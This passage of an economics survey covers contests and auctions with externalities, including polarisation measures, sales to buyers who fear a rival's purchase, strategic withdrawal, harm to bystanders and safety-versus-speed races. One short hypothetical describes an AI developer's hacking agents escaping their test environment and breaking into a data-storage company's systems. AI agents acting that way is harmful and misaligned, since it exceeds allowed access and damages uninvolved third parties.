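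Small efforts are worth little when the highest effort wins. If the centrist spent 10, it would beat both radicals less than 2% of the time, a chance worth about 0.9 to it. In a lottery, a small effort would give it a much better chance. Klose and Kovenock show that centrists still spend nothing however many of them join the contest, as long as every stake involving a centrist stays below the one between the two radicals.

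When one radical faces two centrists, as B faces A and C, the radical always takes part and at least one centrist fights it. Even in the equilibrium where both centrists fight, the radical spends more than either of them, by 41 to 31 in the numerical example.

When there is one contestant in each position, radicals exert more effort than centrists under both the highest-effort rule and a lottery. Only under the highest-effort rule do centrists withdraw completely when two radicals face each other. That rule approximates conflicts in which luck plays little part, while a lottery suits those in which the better-funded side often loses.

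The rule that the highest effort wins explains only part of the difference between the two papers. Esteban and Ray's centrists pool their effort, so a larger centre can produce the same total with less from each member. Each of Klose and Kovenock's centrists acts alone and would have to exert more effort than the radicals. Klose and Kovenock note that a centrist with low enough costs may enter, and that a tight limit on a radical's budget may help the centre win. It also matters that losers bear the cost of their effort. In an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, there is an equilibrium in which the centrist buys the prize.

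### Measures of a divided society

Researchers who study civil conflict often summarise a country's divisions in a single number. In 2011 Esteban and Ray, in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, used their model to work out which number is appropriate. Fractionalisation, F, is the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups. Polarisation, P, multiplies the square of each group's population share by the share of each rival group and the distance between them, and adds up the results. When all distances are 1, the two behave very differently:

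| Population | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Two groups of 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three equal groups | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Ten groups of 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The prize in this model is partly a public good, such as a choice of state religion, and partly private, such as oil revenue that the winners divide among themselves. Let λ be the public share of the prize and α the cohesion of the groups, from 0 if people consider only themselves to 1 if they act for the whole group. In a large population, with ρ standing for spending per person and c′(ρ) for the cost of a little more of it,

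ρ × c′(ρ) ≈ α × [λP + (1 − λ)F]

Fractionalisation is the right measure for predicting conflict when groups fight over something private. Winners divide the spoils, so members of small groups each stand to gain a lot and fight hard, and a country of ten small groups has more conflict than one of two large groups. Polarisation is the right measure when groups fight over something public, because nobody's share shrinks as their group grows. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, also enters the formula for conflict, but its weight approaches zero as the population grows.

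The formula is an approximation that ignores differences in spending per head between groups, such as those between radicals and centrists. Esteban and Ray checked it against exact solutions of their model, using randomly generated societies of five groups. With all distances between groups equal, the correlation between the formula and the exact solutions was 0.99 for a wholly private prize and 0.88 for a wholly public one. The formula tended to understate conflict over private prizes and overstate it over public ones.

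These simulations compare the approximation only with the model, not with actual conflicts. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol had already used the version of P with equal distances in a 2005 study of ethnic conflict across countries, but Esteban and Ray describe such work as a search for whichever index fits the data. Their formula would allow a sharper test. The ratio between the estimated effects of P and F on conflict would indicate whether people were fighting over public or private goods, and researchers could compare this with what was actually in dispute.

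Such a test would need a measure of conflict intensity, such as counts of strikes, riots and political killings. Many studies instead record whether deaths in a civil war pass a threshold. Esteban and Ray warn against using their model to explain why wars begin, because it assumes that the groups are already fighting. The prospect of a costly fight may deter groups from starting a war, so the divisions that make a conflict most intense are not necessarily the ones most likely to start it.

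## Auctions in which a sale harms those who do not buy

In an ordinary auction, unlike a contest, only the buyer pays, but bids still depend on the difference between winning and losing. Suppose A and B each value an object at 90 and each lose 30 if the other buys it. A would rather pay 119 than lose, because buying at that price leaves it 29 worse off and losing leaves it 30 worse off. The same is true of B, so the price climbs to about 120, and both end up about 30 worse off than if the object had not been for sale.

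The average total and the expected losses are the same in an all-pay auction, but the effort in a contest may be wasted, whereas here the seller receives the 120. A seller who knows what buyers fear can therefore design the sale to profit from that fear.

### An incumbent who buys a patent to keep a rival out

In 1982, Gilbert and Newbery studied a simple case in which an incumbent firm and a possible entrant compete for a patent on an innovation that would let the entrant into the market. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 while it has the market to itself, and each firm would earn 40 if the entrant came in. The patent is worth 40 to the entrant. The incumbent would drop from 100 to 40 if the entrant got the patent, so it is worth 60 to the incumbent. The incumbent outbids the entrant, pays about 40 and is left with 60.

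The incumbent has the larger stake whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together, which is usually the case because competition pushes prices down. It would pay the same 40 even for a patent it did not intend to use.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, prove a general result for two bidders who submit sealed bids and know each other's values. The bidder with the larger stake gets the object and pays at least the other's stake. With three or more bidders, a bidder's stake depends on which rival it expects to win, and the outcome is harder to predict.

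### What a seller can charge frightened buyers

In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel and colleagues ask how a seller can earn the most when a sale to one buyer can harm the others. Each buyer i has a value V_i for the object, and a table lists h_ij, the harm that i suffers if j buys it. Together, these values and harms are Linster's lists of values with the signs reversed for the losers. No buyer is harmed if the seller keeps the object, and everybody knows the whole table.

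The seller announces the rules, and each buyer then accepts or refuses to take part. The seller cannot take money from a buyer who refuses or force the object on it. In an ordinary auction, a buyer who refuses gets a payoff of zero, but here it may still suffer when someone else buys. As Jehiel and colleagues put it, buyers cannot "escape to the moon". How much a buyer loses by refusing depends on what the seller does next, so the seller threatens to sell to whichever rival would hurt that buyer most.

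Write w_i for the largest harm that any rival's purchase could do to buyer i. Buyer i expects to lose w_i if it refuses, so it will accept any terms that leave it no worse off than that. The seller can then charge as follows:

- If the seller keeps the object, buyer i suffers no harm and will pay up to w_i.
- If buyer i gets the object, it will pay up to V_i + w_i.
- If j gets the object, buyer i already suffers h_ij and will pay only the rest, w_i − h_ij.

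Adding up the payments gives the seller's revenue:

keeping the object: the sum of all the w's

selling to buyer i: the sum of all the w's + V_i − (the harm i's purchase does to the other buyers)

The two lines differ only in the last two terms, so the seller gains from a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the total harm to the other buyers. If this is true of several buyers, the seller chooses the one whose value exceeds that harm by the most.

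Suppose three buyers each value the object at 10, and each suffers the same harm whichever rival buys it:

| Harm to each loser | Buyer's value minus harm to the others | Seller's choice | Seller's revenue | Payoff of each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | sells | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | sells | 13 | −3 |
| 8 | −6 | keeps the object | 24 | −8 |

With a harm of 3, the buyer pays 10 + 3 = 13 and the losers pay nothing, because they already suffer their worst possible outcome. With a harm of 8, a sale would bring 10 + 8 = 18, but the seller can earn 24 by keeping the object and collecting 8 from each of the three buyers. That is more than twice what the object is worth to anyone.

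Losers may also pay when a sale goes ahead. In the earlier feud over a prize of 90, A and B each lose 30 if the other wins, and C is neutral. A sale to A or B is worth 90 − 30 = 60 to the three of them, and a sale to C is worth 90. The seller therefore sells to C for 90 and charges A and B 30 each for not selling to their enemy, for a total of 150. C gets the prize here but stays out of an all-pay auction against A and B.

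The threats must also work when more than one buyer considers refusing. Jehiel and colleagues specify what happens for every possible set of refusals and ensure that each buyer is a tiny sum better off accepting, whatever the others do. In his lecture slides on the model, *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, Kodritsch (2011) observes that the seller collects what buyers would pay to avoid the outcomes they fear most, on top of the whole gain from trade.

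If the harm is 8, all three buyers would be better off boycotting the sale, since each would get 0 instead of −8. But if the other two stay away, the third can buy the object for slightly less than 10 and make a small gain. So the boycott fails unless the buyers can pay one another to keep it up.

Payments among buyers do not produce a stable outcome either. Suppose the three buyers agree to give the seller 1 each to keep the object. A can offer 5 for it, which leaves both A and the seller better off than under the agreement. B and C would then pay 3 each to stop that sale, but once they do, B and the seller can both gain from a sale to B at 7. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that some group can break away from any agreement and make all its members better off, however the rest respond, unless one buyer values the object so highly that the other values and harms hardly matter.

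### Ukraine's missiles

Jehiel and colleagues count 176 intercontinental missiles in the arsenal Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. Steven Miller estimated that maintaining a working arsenal would cost more than $5 billion a year. Several countries, some in the Middle East, wanted nuclear material or complete weapons. Russia and the United States had no use for the ageing missiles but feared they would spread.

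Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, dismantled its tactical weapons and began dismantling its long-range ones. The United States first pledged $175 million. In 1994 it gave $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards the dismantling, and President Clinton added $200 million. Jehiel and colleagues assume that Russia also cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine wanted $3 billion in total to finish the dismantling.

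Ukraine's case resembles the bottom row of the table, where the seller keeps the object and the parties who fear a sale pay for that. But Ukraine did not hold an auction, and it had its own reason to give up weapons it could barely afford. The payments listed above total less than $2 billion, well under half of Miller's estimate for one year's upkeep. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their result adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy.

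Ukraine also differs from the model in that the United States paid it to dismantle its weapons. In the model, an unsold object harms nobody, so the seller has no reason to destroy it. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu 2006) lets the seller's own possession of the object harm the buyers. It also lets the seller destroy an object that it fails to sell, or threaten to destroy it if a buyer refuses to take part. The threat is useful when the buyer would benefit from anyone else having the object.

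Suppose no sale is worth making, the seller values the object at 5, and destroying it costs 3. Three buyers each lose 4 if the seller keeps the object, which is the worst outcome for them. A seller who keeps it therefore gets 5 and cannot charge the buyers anything. A seller who promises to destroy it collects 4 from each buyer and has 12 − 3 = 9 left. Destroying the object is more profitable whenever the buyers' total harm from the seller keeping it (here 12) exceeds the seller's own value plus the cost of destruction (here 8).

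If each buyer had stood to lose 6, the seller would have collected 18. In *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design*, Lu (2007) proves that revenue rises as it becomes more harmful for the seller to keep the item, and suggests that this helps explain why North Korea tries to convince other countries that its weapons are very powerful. Sellers who expect to be paid for giving up a danger therefore have a reason to create or exaggerate one.

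### When buyers keep their values to themselves

A seller rarely knows what an object is worth to each buyer or how much harm each buyer would do with it. Jehiel and colleagues also study buyers who know their own value for the object and the harm their purchase would do to every other buyer, and who can lie about both.

The harm a buyer causes does not reduce its own payoff, so the buyer has no reason to report that harm truthfully. If the seller favoured buyers who claimed to be harmless, they would all claim to be. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a buyer's chance of getting the object can therefore depend on the values that buyers report but not on the harms they report, so the seller has to use an average for the harm.

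The seller also has trouble capturing a buyer's full value, because a buyer who values the object at 0.9 can pretend to value it at 0.8. The seller must therefore leave the buyer part of the gain as a reward for honesty. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller should count a value of v as only 2v − 1.

Jehiel and colleagues work out an example with two buyers, in which a buyer's value for the object, v, and the harm caused are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average harm is 1/2, so the seller gains from a sale only if 2v − 1 is at least 1/2, which means that v must be at least 3/4. Without the harm, the threshold would be 1/2. A buyer with a value below 3/4 never gets the object but still pays 3/8. The seller's average revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11, which is more than the object could be worth to either buyer. Without the harm, the highest average revenue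 the seller could get would be about 0.42.

The seller sometimes keeps the object when a sale would benefit the two buyers together. A buyer with a value of 0.7 who would cause a harm of only 0.1 gets nothing, although the sale would leave the two buyers 0.6 better off in total. The seller also makes some sales that do more harm than good, such as one to a buyer who has a value of 0.8 and causes a harm of 0.95. In this example, the first outcome occurs in about 34% of all cases and the second in about 5%.

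A seller may make sales that do more harm than good because it cannot tell how dangerous a particular buyer is. If sales harmed no one, the seller's only possible mistake would be selling too rarely. The same would be true if a buyer's value revealed exactly how much harm the buyer would cause, and higher values always meant a larger gain net of harm.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, assume instead that buyers privately know the harm they would suffer from each rival. They focus on auctions in which each buyer can submit only a single number. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each buyer bids its value plus the harm it expects if somebody else wins. A buyer with a value of 90 who would lose 30 if one rival won and nothing if the other did, and who thinks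 both equally likely to win, bids 105. A buyer with a value of 105 who would suffer no harm from either rival also bids 105, so the seller cannot tell them apart.

Among single-bid auctions that treat similar buyers alike and always end in a sale, the second-price auction brings the seller the most money. With two buyers, this holds even if the seller can set a minimum price. An ordinary auction can therefore exploit fear quite well without elaborate threats, because buyers who fear a rival's purchase bid more.

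### Staying away on purpose

If a sale harms nobody, a bidder never loses by taking part, because it can always bid low. When bidders fear harm from a rival's purchase, one bidder's presence alone can push a rival into buying. Jehiel and Moldovanu found that both a likely loser and a likely winner may do better to stay away, even though they are still harmed if somebody else buys.

One example is the fight for control of the French mineral-water company Perrier between the French food group BSN and Italy's Agnelli family, which owned Fiat. After months of struggle, BSN proposed that control go to Nestlé, a powerful rival. According to *The Economist*, BSN's head feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé.

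Suppose each of the three values Perrier at 90 and the harms, which are invented for illustration, are as follows:

| Harm to | if BSN buys | if the Agnellis buy | if Nestlé buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSN | – | 30 | 15 |
| The Agnellis | 40 | – | 5 |
| Nestlé | 5 | 10 | – |

If all three bid, BSN will bid up to 120 to keep Perrier from the Agnellis, and the Agnellis will bid up to 130 to keep it from BSN. The Agnellis win at about 120 and BSN loses 30. If BSN withdraws, the Agnellis face only Nestlé, whom they hardly fear, and will bid no more than 95. Nestlé will bid up to 100, so it wins, and BSN loses only 15.

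Staying in and bidding low would not help BSN, because the Agnellis have a reason to outbid it as long as they think it might bid seriously. BSN made its withdrawal believable by selling its own Perrier shares to Nestlé. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that a sports team could make a similar commitment by first signing another player for the same position, though they know of no team that has done so for this reason. Their model also has another equilibrium, in which Nestlé stays away and the Agnellis win, so the harms alone do not guarantee the outcome BSN wanted.

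A likely winner can also gain by staying out of the auction. In a modified version of the table, a purchase by Nestlé harms the Agnellis by 15 and BSN by 5, while Nestlé loses 10 if BSN buys and 5 if the Agnellis do. With all three bidding, the Agnellis still win, but they pay about 120 for something worth 90 to them and end up 30 worse off. If they stay out, Nestlé outbids BSN and the Agnellis lose only 15. When they do bid, BSN bids high for fear that they will win, and they outbid it because they fear a purchase by BSN.

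Jehiel and Moldovanu also work through a patent that only one of three firms can use. In a numerical version, customers buy 100 − p units at price p, two efficient firms have a unit cost of 20, and the third has a unit cost of 44, which the patent would cut to 30. By their formulas, the patent would raise the third firm's profit from 4 to about 156, a gain of 152, and cut each efficient firm's profit from 676 to about 506, a loss of 170.

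Each efficient firm would therefore pay more to block the sale than the third firm would pay to buy. But either one can block it for both, so each hopes that the other will spend the 152 on a patent it doesn't need. The three firms cannot all take part in equilibrium, because the efficient firm that was going to buy would rather stay away and leave the purchase to the other. If the other does buy, nobody uses the patent, and economists call it a sleeping patent. Jehiel and Moldovanu think this explains why firms that would benefit most from moderate improvements sometimes fail to acquire them. A drastic improvement, by contrast, would be worth more to the third firm than blocking it would be to the other two.

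This reasoning does not settle which efficient firm should pay, and if each waits for the other, the third firm buys the patent cheaply. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities*. One of three bidders harmed or helped the other two by winning, and all three knew one another's values. They ran both first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, and second-price auctions. When a win by the third bidder is harmful, each of the other two wants the other to outbid it. When it is helpful, both gain by letting the third bidder win, but each has to rely on the other to hold back. Park and colleagues report that coordination failures occur, which is a reason for caution about predictions that assume the bidders have coordinated.

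### Threats the seller may not want to carry out

The seller's large revenue depends on buyers believing its threats. Suppose the harm to each of the three buyers who value the object at 10 is 12 instead of 8. If all three accept, the seller keeps the object and collects 36. If A refuses, the seller is supposed to punish A by selling to B for 10 + 12 = 22. But it could collect 24 by keeping the object and charging B and C 12 each. The seller therefore does better not to punish A, and A, foreseeing this, has no reason to pay.

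Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to the announced rules. Without this power, they expect the outcome would usually be even further from the best one for the parties as a whole. A seller who has been paid not to sell may be tempted to break that promise, since it still has an object that somebody wants. Destroying the object, as Ukraine did with its weapons, removes the temptation.

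### Harm that nobody at the auction pays for

When everyone knows the whole table, the seller's best choice also gives the seller and the buyers the highest total value. The seller takes harm to the buyers into account because it can charge them for not harming them, but this reasoning does not apply to anyone who cannot pay.

Suppose the harm is again 8 but C has no money. Keeping the object now brings the seller 8 from each of A and B, or 16, while selling to A still brings 18, so the seller sells. The purchase is worth 10 to A and harms B and C by 8 each, which leaves the three 6 worse off in total than if nobody had bought. A sale harms C as much as before, but that harm no longer affects the seller's choice.

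The rules may also keep out a party that the sale harms. The World Trade Organization lets a country that wins a trade dispute raise tariffs against the offender, but small countries often cannot do much damage that way, and Mexico proposed in 2002 that they should be able to trade the right to retaliate. *The Case for Auctioning Countermeasures in the WTO* (Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger, 2003) analyses an auction for such a right in which the offender cannot bid and the bidders are two countries that import the same good from it. A tariff imposed by either bidder lowers the world price of the good, which benefits both, so each may leave the purchase to the other and sometimes neither bids.

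If the offending country may also bid, it always wins the right to retaliate and leaves it unused, so the seller gets cash compensation and no tariff is imposed. The offender has the most to gain from winning because it would bear all the harm of retaliation, while the two importers would share the benefit. Bagwell and colleagues find that the seller expects more revenue when the offender may bid, but that the governments' total welfare can be higher when it may not.

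Suppressing the patent, as two of the firms wanted, harms customers, who have no part in the auction. If the third firm got the patent, the price would fall from 46 to 42.5. Customers now buy 54 units, and the lower price would be worth about 195 to them in total. The three firms together would lose about 187, so the sale would do slightly more good than harm. A seller following the rule of Jehiel and colleagues would still refuse to sell, because it could collect 170 from each of the two efficient firms for keeping the patent but could collect nothing from their customers for selling it.

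## Harm to bystanders leaves effort unchanged

Contestants, like the seller of a patent, have no reason to count a loss that nobody can charge them for. Suppose three companies compete for a licence worth 90 in a lottery contest, and the winner's plant will pollute a river and cost the people downstream B. A company that spends x while its rivals together spend Y expects

x / (x + Y) × 90 − x

The harm to bystanders, B, does not affect effort because neither the winner nor the losers bear it. Each company therefore spends 20, as in the harmless contest, however large B is.

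| Harm to bystanders (B) | Total effort | Each contestant expects | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | −30 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 10 | −5,970 |

If effort is pure waste, the value to society is the winner's 90, minus the 60 that the three companies spend in total, minus the harm to bystanders, B. With n contestants and a prize of V, this value is V/n − B, so three companies competing for the licence do more good than harm only if B is below 30, and ten companies only if it is below 9. In an all-pay auction the contestants spend 90 in total on average, so any harm to bystanders leaves society worse off.

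If officials chose the winner at random instead, nobody would spend anything, and the licence would be worth granting as long as B was below 90. When B is between 30 and 90, the plant is worth building if the licence is awarded at random, but not if three companies compete for it.

The same total harm leaves society worse off when it falls on the losers than when it falls on bystanders. If each of the two losers loses 30, the total harm is still 60, but the contestants spend 80 instead of 60, and society ends up 50 worse off instead of 30. Contestants spend more to avoid this harm, but each can avoid it only by passing it to someone else, so the extra effort is wasted. Harm discourages effort when the winner has to bear it, as liability rules are meant to ensure.

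The more harmful contestant can be more likely to win. Suppose two companies compete for a licence worth 90 before any spending on waste. One would clean its waste at a cost of 45, and the other would dump it in the river. The licence is therefore worth 45 to the first and 90 to the second, so the second spends twice as much on the contest and wins two times in three. If dumping does 100 of damage to people downstream, society is 10 worse off when the second company wins and 45 better off when the first wins, before counting what both spend on the contest.

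### When a prize is worth competing for

The winner's gain often comes directly from bystanders. A monopoly that earns 90 in extra profit takes it from its customers, who also lose because some of them stop buying at the higher price. Hillman and Long treat this second loss and the resources spent fighting over the monopoly as two separate costs to society. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each unit costs the same to make, the second loss is half the monopoly's profit, or 45. Customers then lose 135 and the winner gains 90. If three contestants spend a total of 60, society is 105 worse off, and preventing the fight but not the monopoly would save only the 60.

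Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017), in *Productive and unproductive competition*, compare what a victory is worth to the winner, V, with what it is worth to society, T. They sort contests into five kinds by the ratio of T to V. Competition is destructive when T is negative, unproductive when it is zero, semi-productive when it lies between zero and V, productive when it equals V and super-productive when it exceeds V. In their formulas, T is the total, including the winner's gain, although one passage describes it as a gain on top of the winner's. In the river example T is therefore 90 − B. The monopoly has a T of −45, so it is destructive.

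Their model also allows for a contest that nobody wins, such as a research race in which every laboratory fails. In its simplest version, a contestant who spends x against a rival's y wins with probability

x / (z + x + y)

where z measures how hard the problem is. It works as if nature held z tickets and kept the prize whenever it drew one of its own. With z = 20 and a prize of 90, each of two firms spends 20. Each wins a third of the time, and a third of the time nobody does.

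The total effort that is best for society depends on T. It equals √(zT) − z, or zero if T is below z, because extra effort is worthwhile only while it raises the chance that somebody succeeds by enough to justify it.

| Others gain or lose | T | Actual total effort | Best total effort | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lose 120 | −30 | 40 | 0 | −60 |
| lose 90 | 0 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| lose 30 | 60 | 40 | 14.6 | 0 |
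| nothing | 90 | 40 | 22.4 | 20 |
| gain 90 | 180 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| gain 230 | 320 | 40 | 60 | 173 |

The last column shows the value to society at the firms' actual effort, which is 40 in every row because neither firm considers T. Competition is better than no research once T exceeds 60, which means the outsiders' loss is below 30. But the firms spend too much until T reaches 180, twice the prize's value to the winner.

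A firm's extra effort raises the chance that somebody makes the discovery, and it also takes some of the rival's chance of being first. The firm gains equally from both effects, but society gains only from the first. When both firms spend 20 and z is 20, half of what a firm gains from a little more effort comes from its rival. In that case, the firm's gain equals society's only if a discovery is worth twice as much to society as to the winner.

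In this version of their model, Guerra and colleagues give the general threshold as T/V = 1 + x/z, where x is what each of the two firms spends. With a third firm, each spends 16.2 and the total rises to 48.7, so T would have to reach about 236 for the overspending to end. They conclude that an industry with few firms may waste less, as long as the firms really compete. Their result is weaker when one firm's research also helps its rivals, because firms then spend less. Competition can even be too weak when T is below V, but only if a rival's research does more to raise a firm's chance of winning than to lower it.

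When a contest can end without a winner, effort also affects how often bystanders suffer. Someone wins 67% of the time with two firms and 71% of the time with three. If a victory harms bystanders by 120, the third firm raises their expected loss from 80 to about 85, even though it does not want to harm them and would have spent the same if its victory did them no harm.

### Damage done before anyone wins

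So far the bystanders' loss has come from the victory, but the effort to win can harm them too. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Paul and Wilhite on the violence that drug traffickers use to gain control of a market. That violence hurts people whether or not any trafficker gains control.

Suppose each unit of effort harms outsiders by 0.5. Contestants ignore this harm too, so their total effort is still (n − 1)V / n, and the total harm is half of that. This harm grows as more contestants join, whereas harm from the victory itself occurs once, regardless of their number. The table compares the two harms for a prize of 90.

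| Contestants | Total effort | Damage from effort | Value to society | Value if victory costs 30 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 81 | 40.5 | −31.5 | −21 |

Drawing the winner's name from a hat would remove the effort and the damage it does, but not the harm from the victory. Limiting the number of contestants works the same way. Either measure would protect people from a violent struggle over a market, but it would not clean up the river. The damage from effort may be larger than the table shows, since players in laboratory contests usually spend much more than the formula predicts.

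Effort can also benefit outsiders. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, models a funder who awards a research grant worth v to one of n identical scientists. A unit of effort on an application costs the scientist c and brings society w, which is negative if the effort does harm. Each scientist spends v(n − 1) / (cn²), a formula without w in it. If society gains m times as much from the grant as the scientist does, the contest is worth

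(m − (c − w)(n − 1) / (cn)) × v

A random draw among the scientists is worth mv. The contest is better only if w is greater than c, meaning that effort benefits society more than it burdens the scientist. Each new applicant adds to the contest's advantage if w exceeds c, but makes the contest worse if w is smaller. If the effort harms outsiders, a random draw is always better. Because Myers's scientists are identical, this comparison leaves out the main argument for a contest, that it may pick better projects.

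Myers thinks writing a grant application may often be useful work. He analysed survey answers from 2,640 professors at US universities, who expected to spend about seven hours a week raising funds. Professors who planned 10% more of other duties, such as teaching, planned about 3% less research, but those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research. Myers thinks this is because preparing an application improves the project and so makes more research worthwhile. The evidence is limited because the answers are professors' own forecasts and only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey.

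Myers also cites a 2018 survey by Schneider, in which scientists estimated that 38% of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. If the other 62% has no value to anyone, the contest beats a random draw only if an hour of that scholarship is worth more than 2.6 times what an hour costs the scientist. Myers considers this plausible because the public usually gains far more from research than the researcher does.

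The effort to develop a product can also harm an outsider by accident. Suppose an AI developer tests how well its agents (programs that act on a computer by themselves) can hack. The agents escape the test environment and break into the systems of a company that stores data for other firms.

That company has nothing to gain from the test but has to pay for the repairs. No developer has won yet, and the harm would be the same if the developer running the test later fell behind its rivals. Unlike the damage in the table, this kind need not rise in proportion to effort, because it depends on how well a developer isolates its tests as well as how many it runs.

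### Whether contestants care about bystanders

These results assume that contestants care only about their own money. A contestant with a conscience may behave differently, depending on what troubles her. Suppose the people downstream lose 60 whichever of the three companies wins, and one company's owner minds their losses half as much as her own.

If a polluter cares about harm to bystanders no matter who causes it, she is 30 worse off whether she wins or loses. Her stake is still 90, and she still spends 20, because spending less would only make another polluter more likely to win the licence.

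If one of the three owners minds the harm downstream only when she causes it, winning is worth 60 to her instead of 90. She then spends 7.3, her two rivals raise their spending to 22 each, and her chance of winning falls from one in three to one in seven. The people downstream still lose 60. If all three owners felt as she does, their total spending would fall from 60 to 40, but the harm downstream would be the same.

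Concern for bystanders can also increase effort. If an owner who cares about bystanders believes that her own plant would be clean and her rivals' plants dirty, she loses 30 when a rival wins, and her stake rises to 120. Three owners who all believed this about themselves would each spend 26.7, the same as if a rival's victory cost each of them 30 directly. They would spend this much even if at least two of them were wrong about how clean their plants would be.

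A contestant's restraint does reduce the damage when the damage comes from effort. If each unit of effort does 0.5 of damage to outsiders and one contestant counts half of that as her own cost, a unit of effort costs her 1.25 instead of 1. She cuts her effort from 20 to 12.8. Her rivals' extra effort offsets about a third of that cut, and the total damage falls from 30 to 27.7.

Contest experiments seem not to have tested this with a passive third party who loses money when somebody wins. Buzard's *Damaging Conflict* comes closest, comparing laboratory all-pay auctions with and without a negative externality. Equilibrium bids were the same in both versions, and average bids did not differ significantly. Bids tended to bunch around two levels in both. The equilibrium would be the same whether the harm fell on outsiders or equally on the winner and the loser, so the result is weak evidence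 about how people treat a helpless victim.

Experimental markets give more direct evidence. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm third parties, or spend more to reduce the harm. In sessions in Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept choosing the less harmful product, which sold at a higher price. Purely selfish buyers would not have paid extra for it, so at least some people gave up money to protect third parties.

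This restraint does not seem to have been a chance result. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, which Bartling and other colleagues published in 2019, and records it as successful. They also found that people's willingness to protect others differed only slightly between concentrated and spread-out harm. That matters for harms such as pollution, where each victim may lose very little.

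A buyer who pays more for the cleaner product spares somebody a loss, as long as nobody else buys the harmful one in her place, but a company that withdraws from the contest for the licence spares nobody, because another company wins it instead. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments in which participants who gave up a profitable but selfish action might see a competitor take it, so they could tell themselves that "if I don't do it, someone else will". The results are consistent with the idea that people use this excuse less when there is a clear social norm against the action.

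An earlier version of the study, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), described the pattern more confidently. It reported that participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but only where no norm classed the selfish action as immoral.

Ziegler and colleagues (2022) found less restraint. Their conference abstract, *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, reports that the same reasoning explained a complete collapse of moral standards in markets where people traded many units. The findings may differ because the markets differed, since a trader who expects others to replace every unit she refuses to trade has little reason to refuse.

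The excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway is stronger in contests over a harmful prize than in most markets, because another contestant will usually win the prize if one withdraws. Most people also regard competing for a licence or a patent as respectable, so the kind of norm that held participants back in Bartling and Özdemir's experiments may be missing. Restraint is more likely where effort itself does visible damage, because a contestant who holds back can then see that she has prevented some of it.

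## Precaution when care costs speed

A company that wants to avoid harming others can leave the contest, but it may also be able to stay in and take more care. Extra care often slows a company down. If a firm tests its new reactor for another year, a careless rival may open one first. Each contestant then has to decide how much accident risk to accept for a better chance of winning.

### Two firms that each choose a risk

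A small model, invented for this text as an illustration, shows where such rivals end up. Two firms race for a prize V. Instead of choosing an effort, firm 1 chooses an accident risk r1 and firm 2 chooses r2, each between 0 and 1. Skipping care makes a firm faster, so firm 1 wins with probability

r1 / (r1 + r2)

Risk works here like tickets in a lottery contest. If firm 1 accepts a risk of 20% and firm 2 a risk of 10%, firm 1 wins two times in three. The winner's project then ends in an accident with the probability that the winner chose. If all goes well, the winner gets V and the loser loses h. After an accident nobody gets the prize, each firm loses L, and outsiders lose B. Firm 1 therefore expects

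r1 / (r1 + r2) × [(1 − r1)V − r1 L] − r2 / (r1 + r2) × [(1 − r2)h + r2 L]

Suppose both firms accept the same risk r, and firm 1 considers accepting slightly more. Its chance of winning rises at the rate 1/(4r). An accident is equally likely whichever firm wins and causes the same shared loss L, so winning is better than losing only if there is no accident, and then by V + h. The marginal gain from accepting more risk is therefore (1 − r)(V + h) / (4r).

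The cost arises when firm 1 would have won anyway, which happens half the time. Extra risk then turns some gains of V into losses of L, so the cost is (V + L) / 2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

(1 − r)(V + h) / (4r) = (V + L) / 2

Solving for r gives

r = (V + h) / (3V + h + 2L)

If the prize is 90 and there is no harm to the loser or from an accident, each firm accepts a risk of one third. The table fixes firm 2's risk at one third and varies firm 1's.

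| Firm 1's risk | Chance of winning | Chance of winning safely | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 21% | 18.7 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 30% | 27 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 30 |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 27 |
| 80% | 71% | 14% | 12.7 |

More care than this loses too many races, and less care spoils too many victories. The two kinds of harm move the equilibrium in opposite directions:

| Loser harm (h) | Shared loss (L) | Risk each firm accepts | Each firm expects | If both took almost no risk |
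|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 30 | 45 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.40 | 18 | 30 |
| 0 | 90 | 0.20 | 18 | 45 |
| 30 | 90 | 0.25 | 0 | 30 |

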